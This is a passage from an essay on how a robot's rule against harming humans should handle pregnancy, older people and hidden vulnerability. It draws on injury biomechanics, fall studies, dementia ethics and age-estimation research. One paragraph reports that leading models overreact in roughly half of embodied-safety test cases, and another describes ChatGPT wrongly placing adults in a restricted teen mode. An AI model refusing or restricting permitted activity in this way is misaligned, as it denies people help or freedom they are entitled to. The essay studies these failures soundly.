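Whether a fetus counts as a second human being matters even more for the duty to prevent harm. If it does, the robot may have to stop the woman from riding a scooter or taking a noisy job. If the robot treats the pregnancy as hers, it can warn her and leave her to decide. Designers can avoid the conflict by counting injuries to a future child only when the robot itself would cause them, without giving the robot any authority over the mother.

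### Johnson Controls

Johnson Controls, an American battery maker, took that authority in 1982. Eight women at the company had become pregnant with high levels of lead in their blood, which can damage a fetus. The company barred all women from jobs with lead exposure unless they had medical proof that they couldn't have children. One woman chose sterilisation to keep her job. Another, a 50-year-old divorcee, lost pay when the company transferred her.

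In *Automobile Workers v. Johnson Controls* (1991), all nine US Supreme Court justices ruled against a company that barred fertile women from jobs involving lead exposure. The majority called the policy sex discrimination because it let fertile men stay in the same jobs despite evidence that lead harms male reproduction too. The company had also refused one man's request for leave to lower his lead level before he fathered a child. Justice Blackmun wrote that "decisions about the welfare of future children must be left to the parents".

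The company also feared lawsuits because more than 40 states allowed claims for injuries before birth, according to ISHN's *Inform employees of risks to unborn children*. The court thought liability unlikely if an employer warned women fully and was not negligent.

A drawback of the ruling is that lead can damage a child who never agreed to the risk, and a mother who needs the wages may not have much choice about it. Cleaner air would protect both the child and the men without taking the mother's job, but the employer has to pay for it.

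A hospital would repeat the company's mistake if it programmed its robots to keep every woman who might be pregnant out of a busy corridor or a noisy plant room. It would do better to slow the robots down, pad them at abdomen height and make their motors quieter. If the plant room is still loud, a robot can tell a pregnant porter about the risk and let her choose whether to go in.

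## Older people

The delivery robot lightly brushed the 86-year-old man in the corridor, and he fell because his balance was poor. His bones were thin, so the fall caused a fracture. A force limit that allowed only for his thin bones would not have prevented this, because the robot's touch was too light to break them.

### Weaker bones and thinner skin

In *Rib Cortical Bone Fracture Risk as a Function of Age*, Larsson, Blennow and colleagues (2021) analysed tests in which a machine stretched small strips of rib from 58 dead donors, aged 17 to 99, until each strip broke. The breaking strain, which is how far the strip stretched as a fraction of its length, fell by about 12% per decade of age. The donor's sex made no significant difference.

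If $\varepsilon$ is the strain, $A$ is the person's age and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the estimated risk of fracture is

$$p = \Phi\left(\frac{\ln \varepsilon + 2.987 + 0.0130A}{0.303}\right).$$

At a strain of 2%, this gives a risk of about 2% at age 25, 18% at 50 and 56% at 75.

Tests on whole bodies show a similar decline. *Chest deflection tolerance to blunt anterior loading is sensitive to age* (Kent and Patrie, 2004) combined 93 tests in which researchers had compressed the chests of corpses with blunt weights, seat belts or airbags. The last row of the table is calculated from the paper's formula.

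| | Age 30 | Age 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Chest compression with a 50% risk of any rib fracture | 35% | 13% |
| Chest compression with a 50% risk of more than six fractures | 43% | 33% |
| Risk of any rib fracture at 20% compression | 12% | 71% |

The difference between younger and older people is much greater for a first fracture than for severe injury. A rule that forbids any broken rib therefore needs to distinguish more sharply between the two groups than one that forbids only a crushed chest.

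The size of the gap is uncertain. Half the bodies were over 60, so the figures for 30-year-olds come from few tests. An older analysis, *Age Effects on Thoracic Injury Tolerance*, put the loss of tolerance between youth and old age at about 20% for blunt impacts, which are similar to being hit by a robot's bumper, but up to 70% for loads from seat belts. Kent and Patrie found that the type of load made no difference. In any case, a slow robot would seldom compress anyone's chest by 13% unless it trapped the person against a wall.

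A robot is more likely to hit a person's shins. In the Swiss crash tests, the 133 kg mobility robot also hit an adult dummy's lower leg, with an estimated fracture risk of 7.7% at 1.0 m/s and 33% at 3.1 m/s. The researchers cited a risk 1.68 times as high for men over 70 and 1.89 times as high for women over 70. If those multipliers apply to the dummy's figures, the risk at 1.0 m/s is about 13% for men over 70 and 15% for women over 70.

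Older skin is thinner, and its layers hold together less firmly, so a sliding contact that would only redden a younger person's forearm can tear an older person's skin. The wound also heals more slowly. Many older people take blood-thinning drugs to prevent strokes, and these drugs let bruises spread and make bleeding inside the skull more dangerous. Such bleeding can take days or weeks to cause symptoms, so a robot that has knocked an older person's head should report it even if the person feels well.

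### From a push to a hip fracture

People in their seventies may look steady until something disturbs their balance. Rizzato, Bozzato and colleagues (2026), in *Age-related changes in static and dynamic postural balance performance*, compared 69 young adults with 61 healthy older adults, whose average age was 72. Both groups swayed over about the same area when standing still, but when the platform under them suddenly slid five centimetres, the older group swayed over an area about 60% larger. A robot that judges an older person's balance by how steadily they stand could easily overestimate how well they would cope with a bump.

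In *Force-Controlled Balance Perturbations Associated with Falls in Older People* (2013), Sturnieks, Menant and colleagues in Sydney measured how much force it takes to unbalance an older person. They fitted 242 people, aged 80 on average, with a harness and a belt attached to a motor, which pulled for about half a second at unpredictable moments. On average, people had to take a step when the pull reached 46 N backwards, 50 N forwards or 70.5 N sideways. The backward figure is about a quarter of the average force at which a padded blow to the thigh hurt the Fraunhofer volunteers, so a push can unbalance someone without hurting them.

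The motor's force rose, held and fell over 0.6 seconds, so a 46 N pull delivered momentum of about $46 \times 0.4 \approx 18$ newton-seconds. By the collision formula, a 60 kg robot that runs into the average participant, who weighed 71 kg, and doesn't bounce off delivers the same momentum at

$$v = 18 \times \left(\frac{1}{60} + \frac{1}{71}\right) \approx 0.55 \text{ m/s},$$

which is less than half of walking pace. This is only a rough guide, because a bump at the shin unbalances people differently from a pull at the waist. Most people who have to step also recover, and the study doesn't show how many would have fallen.

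Older people often fall even when no robot is involved. *Development and piloting of a perturbation stationary bicycle robotic system* gives the usual estimates that over 30% of older people living at home fall each year, that about 50% of those aged 80 or over do, and that 20% to 30% of those who fall are injured.

The best evidence on what happens when older people fall comes from video. In *The Effect of Fall Biomechanics on Risk for Hip Fracture*, Yang, Komisar and colleagues (2020) analysed videos of 2,377 falls in two Canadian care homes. Thirty of the falls (1.26%) broke a hip, all of them from standing height. Among falls from that height, about 4% of those in which the resident landed sideways broke a hip, compared with under 1% of the others.

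Designers can't avoid hip fractures by choosing a safer direction to push. Many residents turned as they fell, so falls that began forwards broke hips about as often as falls that began sideways. Falls that began backwards were less dangerous, but in the Sydney tests it took the least force to make people lose their balance in that direction. Hip protectors (padded undergarments) roughly halved the risk of a hip fracture.

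Yang and colleagues cite an older estimate that nearly a quarter of patients die within a year of a hip fracture. A more recent figure is lower. Sun, Tecce and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding One-year Mortality Rates and Comorbidity Burden in Older Adults*, found that 11.6% of 197,222 patients aged 65 to 90 had died within a year. Multiplying the rates gives

$$0.0126 \times 0.116 \approx 0.0015,$$

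or about three deaths for every 2,000 falls. Some of those patients would have died anyway, since the ones who died had more existing illnesses. On the other hand, care-home residents are frailer than the average patient, and the calculation leaves out deaths from head injuries.

Pushes sometimes kill older people. The University of Minnesota reported on a study of deaths after incidents between residents of American care homes, in which 44% involved a push and a fall. McKnight's Senior Living described a second study of 101 incidents, most of them pushes, in which the victims died an average of 17 days later. Both studies included only incidents that ended in death, so neither can show how many similar pushes did no harm.

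### Push, fall or fracture

A rule against harming humans could set the threshold at the push, the fall or the fracture. If it counted only a broken hip, the clearest injury of the three, a robot could knock down dozens of care-home residents before a violation appeared on its record.

The push is the only one of the three that the robot fully controls. Designers can predict little about the outcome from its force, though, unless they know who is being pushed. Courts look mainly at the push to decide blame and, under the thin-skull rule, at the fracture to decide compensation. Even then, they may hold nobody responsible. Monash Lens' *Violence between residents in nursing homes can lead to death* reports that, in Australian research on deaths from aggression between residents, only a quarter led to an inquest and criminal charges were rare.

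Falls are the most useful events for designers to count, because a robot can usually detect one and they happen often enough to reveal a bad design before anybody breaks a hip. Even a fall that breaks no bones can leave someone bruised, stuck on the floor for hours or afraid to walk. Designers could therefore treat every fall that the robot causes as a breach, whether or not it injures anyone.

A rule against harming humans shouldn't treat all falls near a robot alike. The *Statement on falls in long‐term care facilities by the Japan Geriatrics Society* (2022) points out that some high-risk residents will fall even when staff take proper precautions, and that a resulting fracture isn't necessarily due to negligence. If a robot had to prevent every fall, its safest course would be to keep residents in their chairs. Care homes have done this with belts and locked trays, but residents who sit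 all day lose the strength they need to stand.

### Pain as a warning

If old age raised the threshold for pain and lowered the threshold for tissue failure, both changes would reduce the safety margin of limits set at the onset of pain.

*Age changes in pain perception* (Lautenbacher, Peters and colleagues, 2017) combined 31 studies that compared the pain thresholds of young adults with those of healthy adults over 60. Overall, thresholds were 0.82 standard deviations higher in the older groups, but the difference depended heavily on what caused the pain.

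| Stimulus | Studies | Difference in threshold (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Radiant heat | 4 | 2.34 |
| Heated plate on the skin | 12 | 0.53 |
| Pressure | 12 | 0.003 |

The figure for heated plates means that the average older person has a higher threshold than about 70% of young adults. For pressure, the difference is almost zero. Lautenbacher and colleagues suggest that this is because heat mainly stimulates nerve endings near the surface of the skin, while pressure also reaches deeper ones.

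Another review from the same year, *Age-related changes in pain sensitivity in healthy humans* (2017), found nearly the opposite, with lower pressure thresholds in older adults and no difference for contact heat. A later experiment by Zhi, Zhang and colleagues, *Age-associated changes in multimodal pain perception*, supports Lautenbacher and colleagues on both points. An earlier review of foot pain, *Understanding the nature and mechanism of foot pain*, reports a pressure threshold about 15% higher in old age. The evidence that the heat pain threshold rises with age is therefore fairly good but disputed, and there is no consistent evidence that the pressure pain threshold does.

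The safety margin for bumps still shrinks, because the tissue weakens even if the pain threshold stays put. Nobody knows how age changes the Fraunhofer researchers' rough ratio of three between the load that bruises and the load that hurts. If bruising followed the same decline as rib bone, 12% per decade, then between the ages of 40 and 80 the ratio would fall from 3 to about

$$3 \times 0.88^4 \approx 1.8.$$

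That would leave some margin for the average person but little for someone with a high pain threshold. For heat, the margin is probably smaller in older people, because they tend to feel pain at a higher temperature and burn at a lower one. A robot that carries soup or has a warm casing therefore needs a lower temperature limit for older people, and shouldn't wait for them to flinch.

The studies also left out the people for whom pain is the least reliable warning. Lautenbacher and colleagues excluded anyone who was ill or took painkillers. Diabetes can numb the feet, and a person with advanced dementia may feel pain but be unable to report it.

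### Fright, confusion and abuse

A fright can physically injure an older person without any contact. If a robot comes up silently behind a woman with poor balance, she may turn too fast and fall.

Confusion can be an injury too. Delirium is sudden, severe confusion that often follows an illness or operation. It may pass within days, but doctors recognise it as a disorder, so it would meet even a test that requires a diagnosis. The Royal College of Physicians (2026) reports that hip fracture patients with delirium are three times as likely as others to die in hospital, and three times as likely to need to move to a care home. Lost sleep may contribute to delirium. In 2016 Edward Litton and colleagues combined trials in intensive care and found about 40% less delirium among patients who wore earplugs, though some trials also changed other things. A robot that rattles past an old man's bed all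 night may therefore injure him by contributing to delirium.

Isolation is harder to attribute to a machine. In 2012 Amanda and Noel Sharkey, who study robot ethics, warned that care robots could reduce older people's contact with other people. If a robot takes over an older woman's meal deliveries from a carer who used to stop for a chat, the robot has not hurt her, but she may go a week without a conversation. The hospital or care company decided to replace the carer, so it makes more sense to hold that organisation accountable than the robot.

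Elder abuse law sets a lower threshold for mental harm than most criminal law. In California, abuse of anyone aged 65 or over includes causing "mental suffering", which covers fear, agitation and confusion as well as severe depression, and no diagnosis is necessary. But the suffering must come from conduct such as threats, harassment or malicious deception, so a robot that accidentally startles someone has not abused them. WHO's wider definition includes a single act, or a failure to act, that causes an older person harm or distress within a relationship of trust.

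In England, the Care Act 2014 protects adults of any age who need care and can't protect themselves from abuse. Those criteria seem a better basis than age for a rule about robots. A healthy 70-year-old judge doesn't need special protection from rudeness, but a man of 50 with early dementia may depend completely on whoever brings his meals.

### Comforting a person with a false belief

A woman with dementia asks a care-home robot when her husband, who died ten years ago, will be home. If the robot tells her he is dead, she may grieve as if she had just heard, then forget and ask again. If it says he is at work, she will probably relax.

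Human carers often choose to lie. Ian James and colleagues reported in 2006 that about 96% of the care staff they surveyed had lied to residents with dementia, usually to spare them distress. The strongest reason to lie to this woman is that the truth is no use to her, because she can't remember it long enough to mourn.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow objected in 2002 to robot pets for older people, because most of the benefit depends on the owner mistaking the robot for something that cares. He argued that people have an interest in seeing the world as it is, and that a pleasant delusion damages this interest even if they never find out. This harm would not show up in a comparison of the owner's feelings with and without the delusion.

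Whether the lie wrongs the woman depends largely on which wishes count, those she had before her illness or those she has now. Ronald Dworkin argued in 1993 that the values a person held while competent keep their authority after dementia sets in. On his view, the lie wrongs her if she always insisted on the truth. Rebecca Dresser replied that carers should attend to the person in front of them, who may no longer have those values. When Anna Day and colleagues interviewed people with dementia in 2011, many accepted lies told in their best interests. The study was small, and people in the later stages can't easily take part in such interviews.

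Robot pets are a milder case, since nobody has to say anything false. In 2017 Wendy Moyle and colleagues reported a trial of Paro, a robotic seal, with 415 care-home residents with dementia. Compared with usual care, Paro improved their mood and reduced their agitation. Its only advantage over an identical seal with the robotics switched off was that it held their attention better. Much of the comfort seems to come from having a soft toy, which few people would consider deceptive.

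Loughborough University's *Clearer rules needed to keep home care robots safe, ethical and effective* describes a 2025 report recommending that users understand what care robots can and can't do. An explanation would be enough for most users, but some people with dementia can't retain one.

A robot can often avoid both correcting and deceiving the woman by asking about her husband, as good carers already do. If she presses for an answer and the truth has devastated her before, a comforting falsehood is probably the smaller harm. A lie is much harder to justify when it serves somebody else, for example by getting her to stop bothering the staff. A robot that can tell thousands of residents the same convenient lie also needs a stricter rule than one tired carer does.

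### Age or frailty

An obvious objection to any limit based on age is that people of the same age differ greatly in frailty, and the rib data support it. At any given age, a person one standard deviation above the average has a breaking strain about 1.8 times that of a person one standard deviation below it, while the average at 50 is only about 1.5 times the average at 80. Some of the spread must come from differences between strips of bone from the same person, since the analysis used only one strip per person, but age clearly leaves a lot unexplained.

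The same is true of falls. In the Sydney study, 44% of the participants fell during the following year, and those who fell were no older on average than those who didn't. Age also didn't predict which of the filmed falls broke a hip, but nearly everyone in those care homes was old and unwell, so an effect of age would have been hard to detect.

Doctors measure frailty in several ways. In 2001, Linda Fried and colleagues proposed a test with five signs: unintended weight loss, exhaustion, a weak grip, slow walking and little physical activity. Anyone with three or more counts as frail. In their study of over 5,000 Americans aged 65 and over, about 7% met the definition, and most people in their late eighties did not. Kenneth Rockwood and colleagues instead calculate the share of health problems on a list that a person has, so someone with 10 of 40 has a frailty index of $10/40 = 0.25$. They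 also devised a nine-point scale that staff can fill in from a short description of how someone manages daily life.

These measures predict falls and deaths, but nobody designed them to predict how hard a robot can safely bump someone. Even a direct test of balance is poor at distinguishing people who will fall from those who won't. In Sydney, the backward pull needed to make people step averaged 44 N for those who later fell and 47 N for the others, and individual results in both groups varied by far more than this 3 N difference.

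Age still matters when frailty is known. In 2007 Kristine Ensrud and colleagues found that frail older women broke their hips about 40% more often than robust women, after allowing for age and other risks. Hip fracture rates roughly double with every five or six years of age, so being frail added about as much risk as being three years older.

Frailty predicts falls better than age does, though age still helps to predict fractures. Neither would identify the risk to a fit woman of 68 who takes a blood thinner. She could pass all five of Fried's tests for frailty and still bleed dangerously after a knock on the head.

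## Telling who is vulnerable and treating people differently

A robot can push a woman on crutches more gently than it would push a porter only if it can tell them apart. Crutches are easy to see, but many conditions that make a bump or a remark dangerous are not, so a robot that sorts people by vulnerability will misjudge some of them.

### What shows and what doesn't

Height is one of the easiest things for a robot to measure, and anyone about a metre tall is probably a small child. But an adult with dwarfism may be no taller than an eight-year-old, and a wheelchair user's head is also at about a child's height. A slow, shuffling gait suggests poor balance, but the person may just be reading a phone while walking.

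The robot can't tell by looking that someone is in early pregnancy, takes a blood thinner, is extremely sensitive to sound, or has been left terrified of things coming up from behind by a past assault. People usually know these things about themselves, and a hospital may have them on file, so the robot could ask or read a wristband. Osteoporosis is harder to find out about because it usually causes no symptoms until a bone breaks. Asking would also have missed many of the *Pokémon* viewers, who didn't know they were at risk.

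### When to slow down for everyone

A robot may injure a child if it mistakes her for an adult. If it mistakes an adult for a child, it may waste his time, refuse to hand him a hot drink or talk to him like a toddler. In a small 2009 study, Kristine Williams and colleagues found that care-home residents with dementia were more likely to resist care when staff used baby talk.

An invented example shows how to weigh the two mistakes. Suppose that slowing down for someone delays the delivery robot by 5 seconds. Suppose also that it can safely pass a sturdy person at any speed and anyone at low speed, but has a 1 in 20,000 chance of knocking over a vulnerable person if it passes her at full speed. If the hospital counts a fall as equal to a million seconds of delay, or about eleven and a half days, the expected harm of passing her at full speed is equal to 50 seconds of delay.

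Let $c$ be the cost of slowing down (5), $h$ the expected cost of passing a vulnerable person at full speed (50), and $q$ the share of people who are vulnerable. A robot that sorts people misses a share $m$ of the vulnerable ones and needlessly slows down for a share $f$ of the others. Its average cost per encounter is

$$q\,[\,m h + (1-m)\,c\,] + (1-q)\,f c,$$

while a robot that slows down for everyone always pays $c$. Slowing down for everyone is better when

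$$q\,m\,(h-c) > (1-q)(1-f)\,c.$$

The left side is the extra harm to vulnerable people whom the sorting misses, and the right side is the time saved by passing sturdy people at full speed. The table gives the average loss in seconds when the robot needlessly slows down for 10% of sturdy people.

| Place | Share vulnerable | Full speed for all | Slow for all | Sorting, 5% missed | Sorting, 25% missed |
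|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office lobby | 2% | 1.0 | 5.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Hospital corridor | 30% | 15.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 5.2 |
| Care home | 70% | 35.0 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 11.5 |

In the lobby, sorting people by vulnerability is worthwhile even if it is rather inaccurate. In the care home, it is worthwhile only if it misses fewer than about 4% of vulnerable people, and in the corridor only if it misses fewer than about 23%.

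If a third of the vulnerable people in the corridor have hidden conditions, the robot will miss about 30% of vulnerable people even with a perfect camera. The figure is slightly below a third because the robot will slow down for a tenth of the hidden cases by accident. Since 30% is above 23%, the robot should slow down for everyone unless it has another source of information.

The robot could also sort more cautiously by slowing down whenever it is in doubt. If that cut the misses in the corridor from 25% to 5% but made the robot slow down for 60% of sturdy people, the average loss would be 4.3 seconds, which is still better than slowing down for everyone. Whether sorting is better also depends heavily on how bad the hospital thinks a fall is. If the hospital gave a fall ten times the weight, sorting in the corridor would have to miss fewer than about 2% of vulnerable people to remain better.

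California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act similarly requires online businesses either to estimate users' ages or to give everyone the protections meant for children, according to Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) in *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*. They found that neither this law nor the other American, British and European rules they examined set an acceptable error rate. The corridor example suggests that no single rate would suit every service, because the acceptable rate depends on how many of the users are children and what a mistake would do to them.

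### Guessing people's ages

Researchers at the Swiss university EPFL, who ran the crash tests with child dummies, have proposed that robots label pedestrians by age or gender, within privacy guidelines, so that the robots can take more care around children and older people. But their experiments measured collisions and didn't test whether a robot could apply the labels correctly.

Software can estimate age from a face. In 2014 the best algorithm in a test by the US standards agency NIST was wrong by 4.3 years on average, and was within five years of the truth for 67% of people. Newer tests include "Challenge 25", named after the shop policy of asking anyone who looks under 25 for proof of age. In one round of these tests, the lowest rate at which under-age people passed for at least 25 was 1.7%, give or take a percentage point, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation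 update show demographic, accuracy gains*. The wide margin keeps that rate down, but it also means many people in their early twenties have to prove their age. A robot's view may also be worse than a passport photo. NIST notes that the webcam pictures it uses from border crossings often have poor light and turned heads.

Voices are less reliable, at least for general-purpose models. Stewart and colleagues played recordings of children aged 5 to 11 to several audio models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked whether the speaker was over 13. The models wrongly answered "yes" between 2.5% and 42.5% of the time, depending on the model and the recordings. On one set of clips, Gemini's age estimates were off by 1.5 years on average, whereas guessing "seven" for every child would have been off by only 1.1. These models are now old. Every speaker was also a child, so the study doesn't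 measure how often models mistake adults for children.

Repeated checks make it more likely that a child will be mistaken for someone older at least once. With background noise, Gemini wrongly judged a child to be over 13 in 6.1% of its answers, but the researchers asked 27 times about each child, and 67.9% of the children passed as over 13 at least once. A robot that reassesses a child every few seconds would have the same problem if it sped up after a single wrong guess. It would do better to stay slow once anything suggests that the person is a child.

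Someone must also decide what happens when a model gives no answer. In one test on children, 42.5% of an OpenAI model's answers were wrong, but it often declined to answer. Counting all the children, the error rate is 14.7% if the system treats those without an answer as children, and 80.1% if it treats them as adults. Some failures were even harder to notice because no error message appeared, as when a faulty software library scrambled the recordings before they reached Gemini, which then estimated a seven-year-old's age as 48.

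Stewart and colleagues counted a speaker as over 13 only if the model both said so and gave an age of at least 13. This cross-check brought the error rate below 3% in ten of twelve combinations of model and test.

ChatGPT estimates age mainly from behaviour. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists signals such as the topics people discuss, the times of day they use it and the account's age. Accounts that seem to belong to someone under 18 move to a version called ChatGPT for Teens, which limits content such as graphic violence and romantic role play. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that an earlier version of the system mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time.

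An October 2026 test, reported in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, was more discouraging. Testers used accounts registered to adults for many days, and none of the accounts moved to the teen version, even after the testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. Test accounts may not produce the same patterns as a real teenager's, but a system meant to protect children ought to react when a user says they are 13. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes the opposite mistake, with adults stuck in the teen version.

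### Recognising what is dangerous for whom

Knowing someone's age helps only if the robot also knows what could hurt a person of that age. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark tests this with questions based partly on injury records from about 100 American hospital emergency departments, which report some 500,000 injuries a year. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* describes using a language model to make some questions harder by adding a fact that reverses the right answer. For example, handing someone a hot coffee is fine, but not if the question adds that the person is three years old.

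*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version. One scenario comes from a report about a three-year-old with his grandmother's pill in his mouth. The model has to name the most likely injury, judge how severe it would be and predict whether a proposed action, such as telling the grandmother, would help. The three best models of September 2025 named the injury correctly 92.3% of the time on average, but the top score for judging the effect of an action was 74%.

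Newer models would probably score higher, but the written scenario gives the child's age as three, which a robot in a corridor would have to work out. Hospital records also leave out nearly all the bumps and frights that don't send anyone to hospital, and the threshold is most disputed in those cases.

Later tests suggest that spotting danger in a robot's own movements is still difficult. In *WAtcher* (2026), ten general-purpose models had to judge whether a planned movement would cause an accident within about a second. The best reached a balanced accuracy of 73.0%, the average of the share of dangerous movements it caught and the share of safe ones it let through. A specialised detector averaged 94.2%. In one version, it caught 94 of 100 hazards and raised 10 false alarms among 200 safe movements. Even this would be a nuisance in ordinary use, because if one movement in a thousand were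 dangerous, the detector would raise more than 50 false alarms for every hazard it caught.

The leading models seem to err on the side of caution. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) reports two scores, "Under" and "Over", which appear to be the percentages of cases where a model reacts too little or too much. On single snapshots, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.6 and 49.2, while a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, scored 64.7 and 1.9. Overreacting half the time might be acceptable in a care home if the robot misses so little, but people in an office lobby would soon switch it off.

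Models that directly control a robot's movements can be much less careful. *ROBOSHACKLES* (2026) tested eight of them in dangerous scenes, such as one with a person's hand in the way, and they acted unsafely in about 96% to 100% of cases. Safety training cut the rate for another model from 98.92% to 9.67%. But the test counted almost any movement as unsafe, so a robot that never moved would have passed. Staying still is often right when a hand is in the way, but it won't keep a toddler from falling down a staircase.

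### Privacy, stereotypes and paternalism

A robot that treats people differently has to collect information about them, including about visitors who never agreed to it. Correcting its mistakes can require even more personal information. For example, an adult whom ChatGPT takes for a teenager may have to send a selfie or an identity document to a company called Persona to get the adult version back. OpenAI says that Persona deletes the images within seven days and that OpenAI never receives them, but some adults would still rather not send them.

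Even guessing a person's age from a conversation can be intrusive. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*, built a system that looks for signs such as school timetables and parents' rules. They warn that running it too readily would profile people needlessly, while running it too rarely would miss children who need protection. A mention of school isn't enough to trigger it, since the user might be a teacher. When the evidence is too weak, their test counts the user as an adult, though they suggest that a real service could ask for clarification or apply a cautious policy.

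A robot can often manage with much less information. It can measure someone's height from a picture and delete the picture immediately. A wristband can transmit a 20 N limit on pushing without revealing that the wearer has a bone disease. If the robot is gentle with everybody, it needs no personal information at all. The calculation of delays and falls leaves out this advantage.

Sorting also means judging people by their group. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in 2003 that this is unavoidable and often fair. He defended rules such as a fixed retirement age for airline pilots, even though some pilots over the limit still fly well. His argument works best when the generalisation is sound and there is no better way to sort people. Gender is doubtful on both counts. The EPFL team cited a higher risk of shin fractures for women, but in the tests on ribs the donor's sex made no significant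 difference. Age is a better guide, though frailty predicts falls more accurately, and a robot can look for signs of it in how someone walks.

The complaint about paternalism goes back to John Stuart Mill, who wrote in 1859 that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to interfere with him. It has much more force against care that restricts the person being protected than against care that doesn't. A robot that slows down near an old woman restricts only itself. If it bars her from the corridor for her own safety, it restricts her, as Johnson Controls restricted fertile women by keeping them out of its better-paid jobs. The teen version of ChatGPT also restricts the user, so wrongly placing an adult there is a greater injustice to him than having a robot pass him slowly.

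*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), published by an American technology think tank, argues against both age verification and blanket bans for chatbots. It favors parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Parental controls do little for a child whose parents don't use them, but a safeguard that applies to everyone would still cover that child. For example, a chatbot can be designed never to encourage suicide, whatever the user's age.

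People can also signal that they need extra care. London Underground has handed out "Baby on board" badges since 2005 so that pregnant women can get a seat before the pregnancy shows. Since 2016, a growing number of airports and shops have recognised a sunflower lanyard as a sign of a hidden disability. A robot could learn to recognise both. Both are voluntary, and the lanyard doesn't reveal the diagnosis. But such signals don't help people who don't know they are vulnerable, or a man with dementia who forgets to put his lanyard on, so the robot would still need to be careful by default.

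The robot can take anyone's word for it when they ask for more care, as long as this can't halt deliveries altogether. A man who falsely asks it to be gentle delays it by only a few seconds. It should require better evidence before it takes less care than usual, because a 13-year-old who claims to be an adult may lose protection she needs. A healthy woman of 80 who is tired of a robot creeping past her should be able to tell it once to treat her like everyone else.
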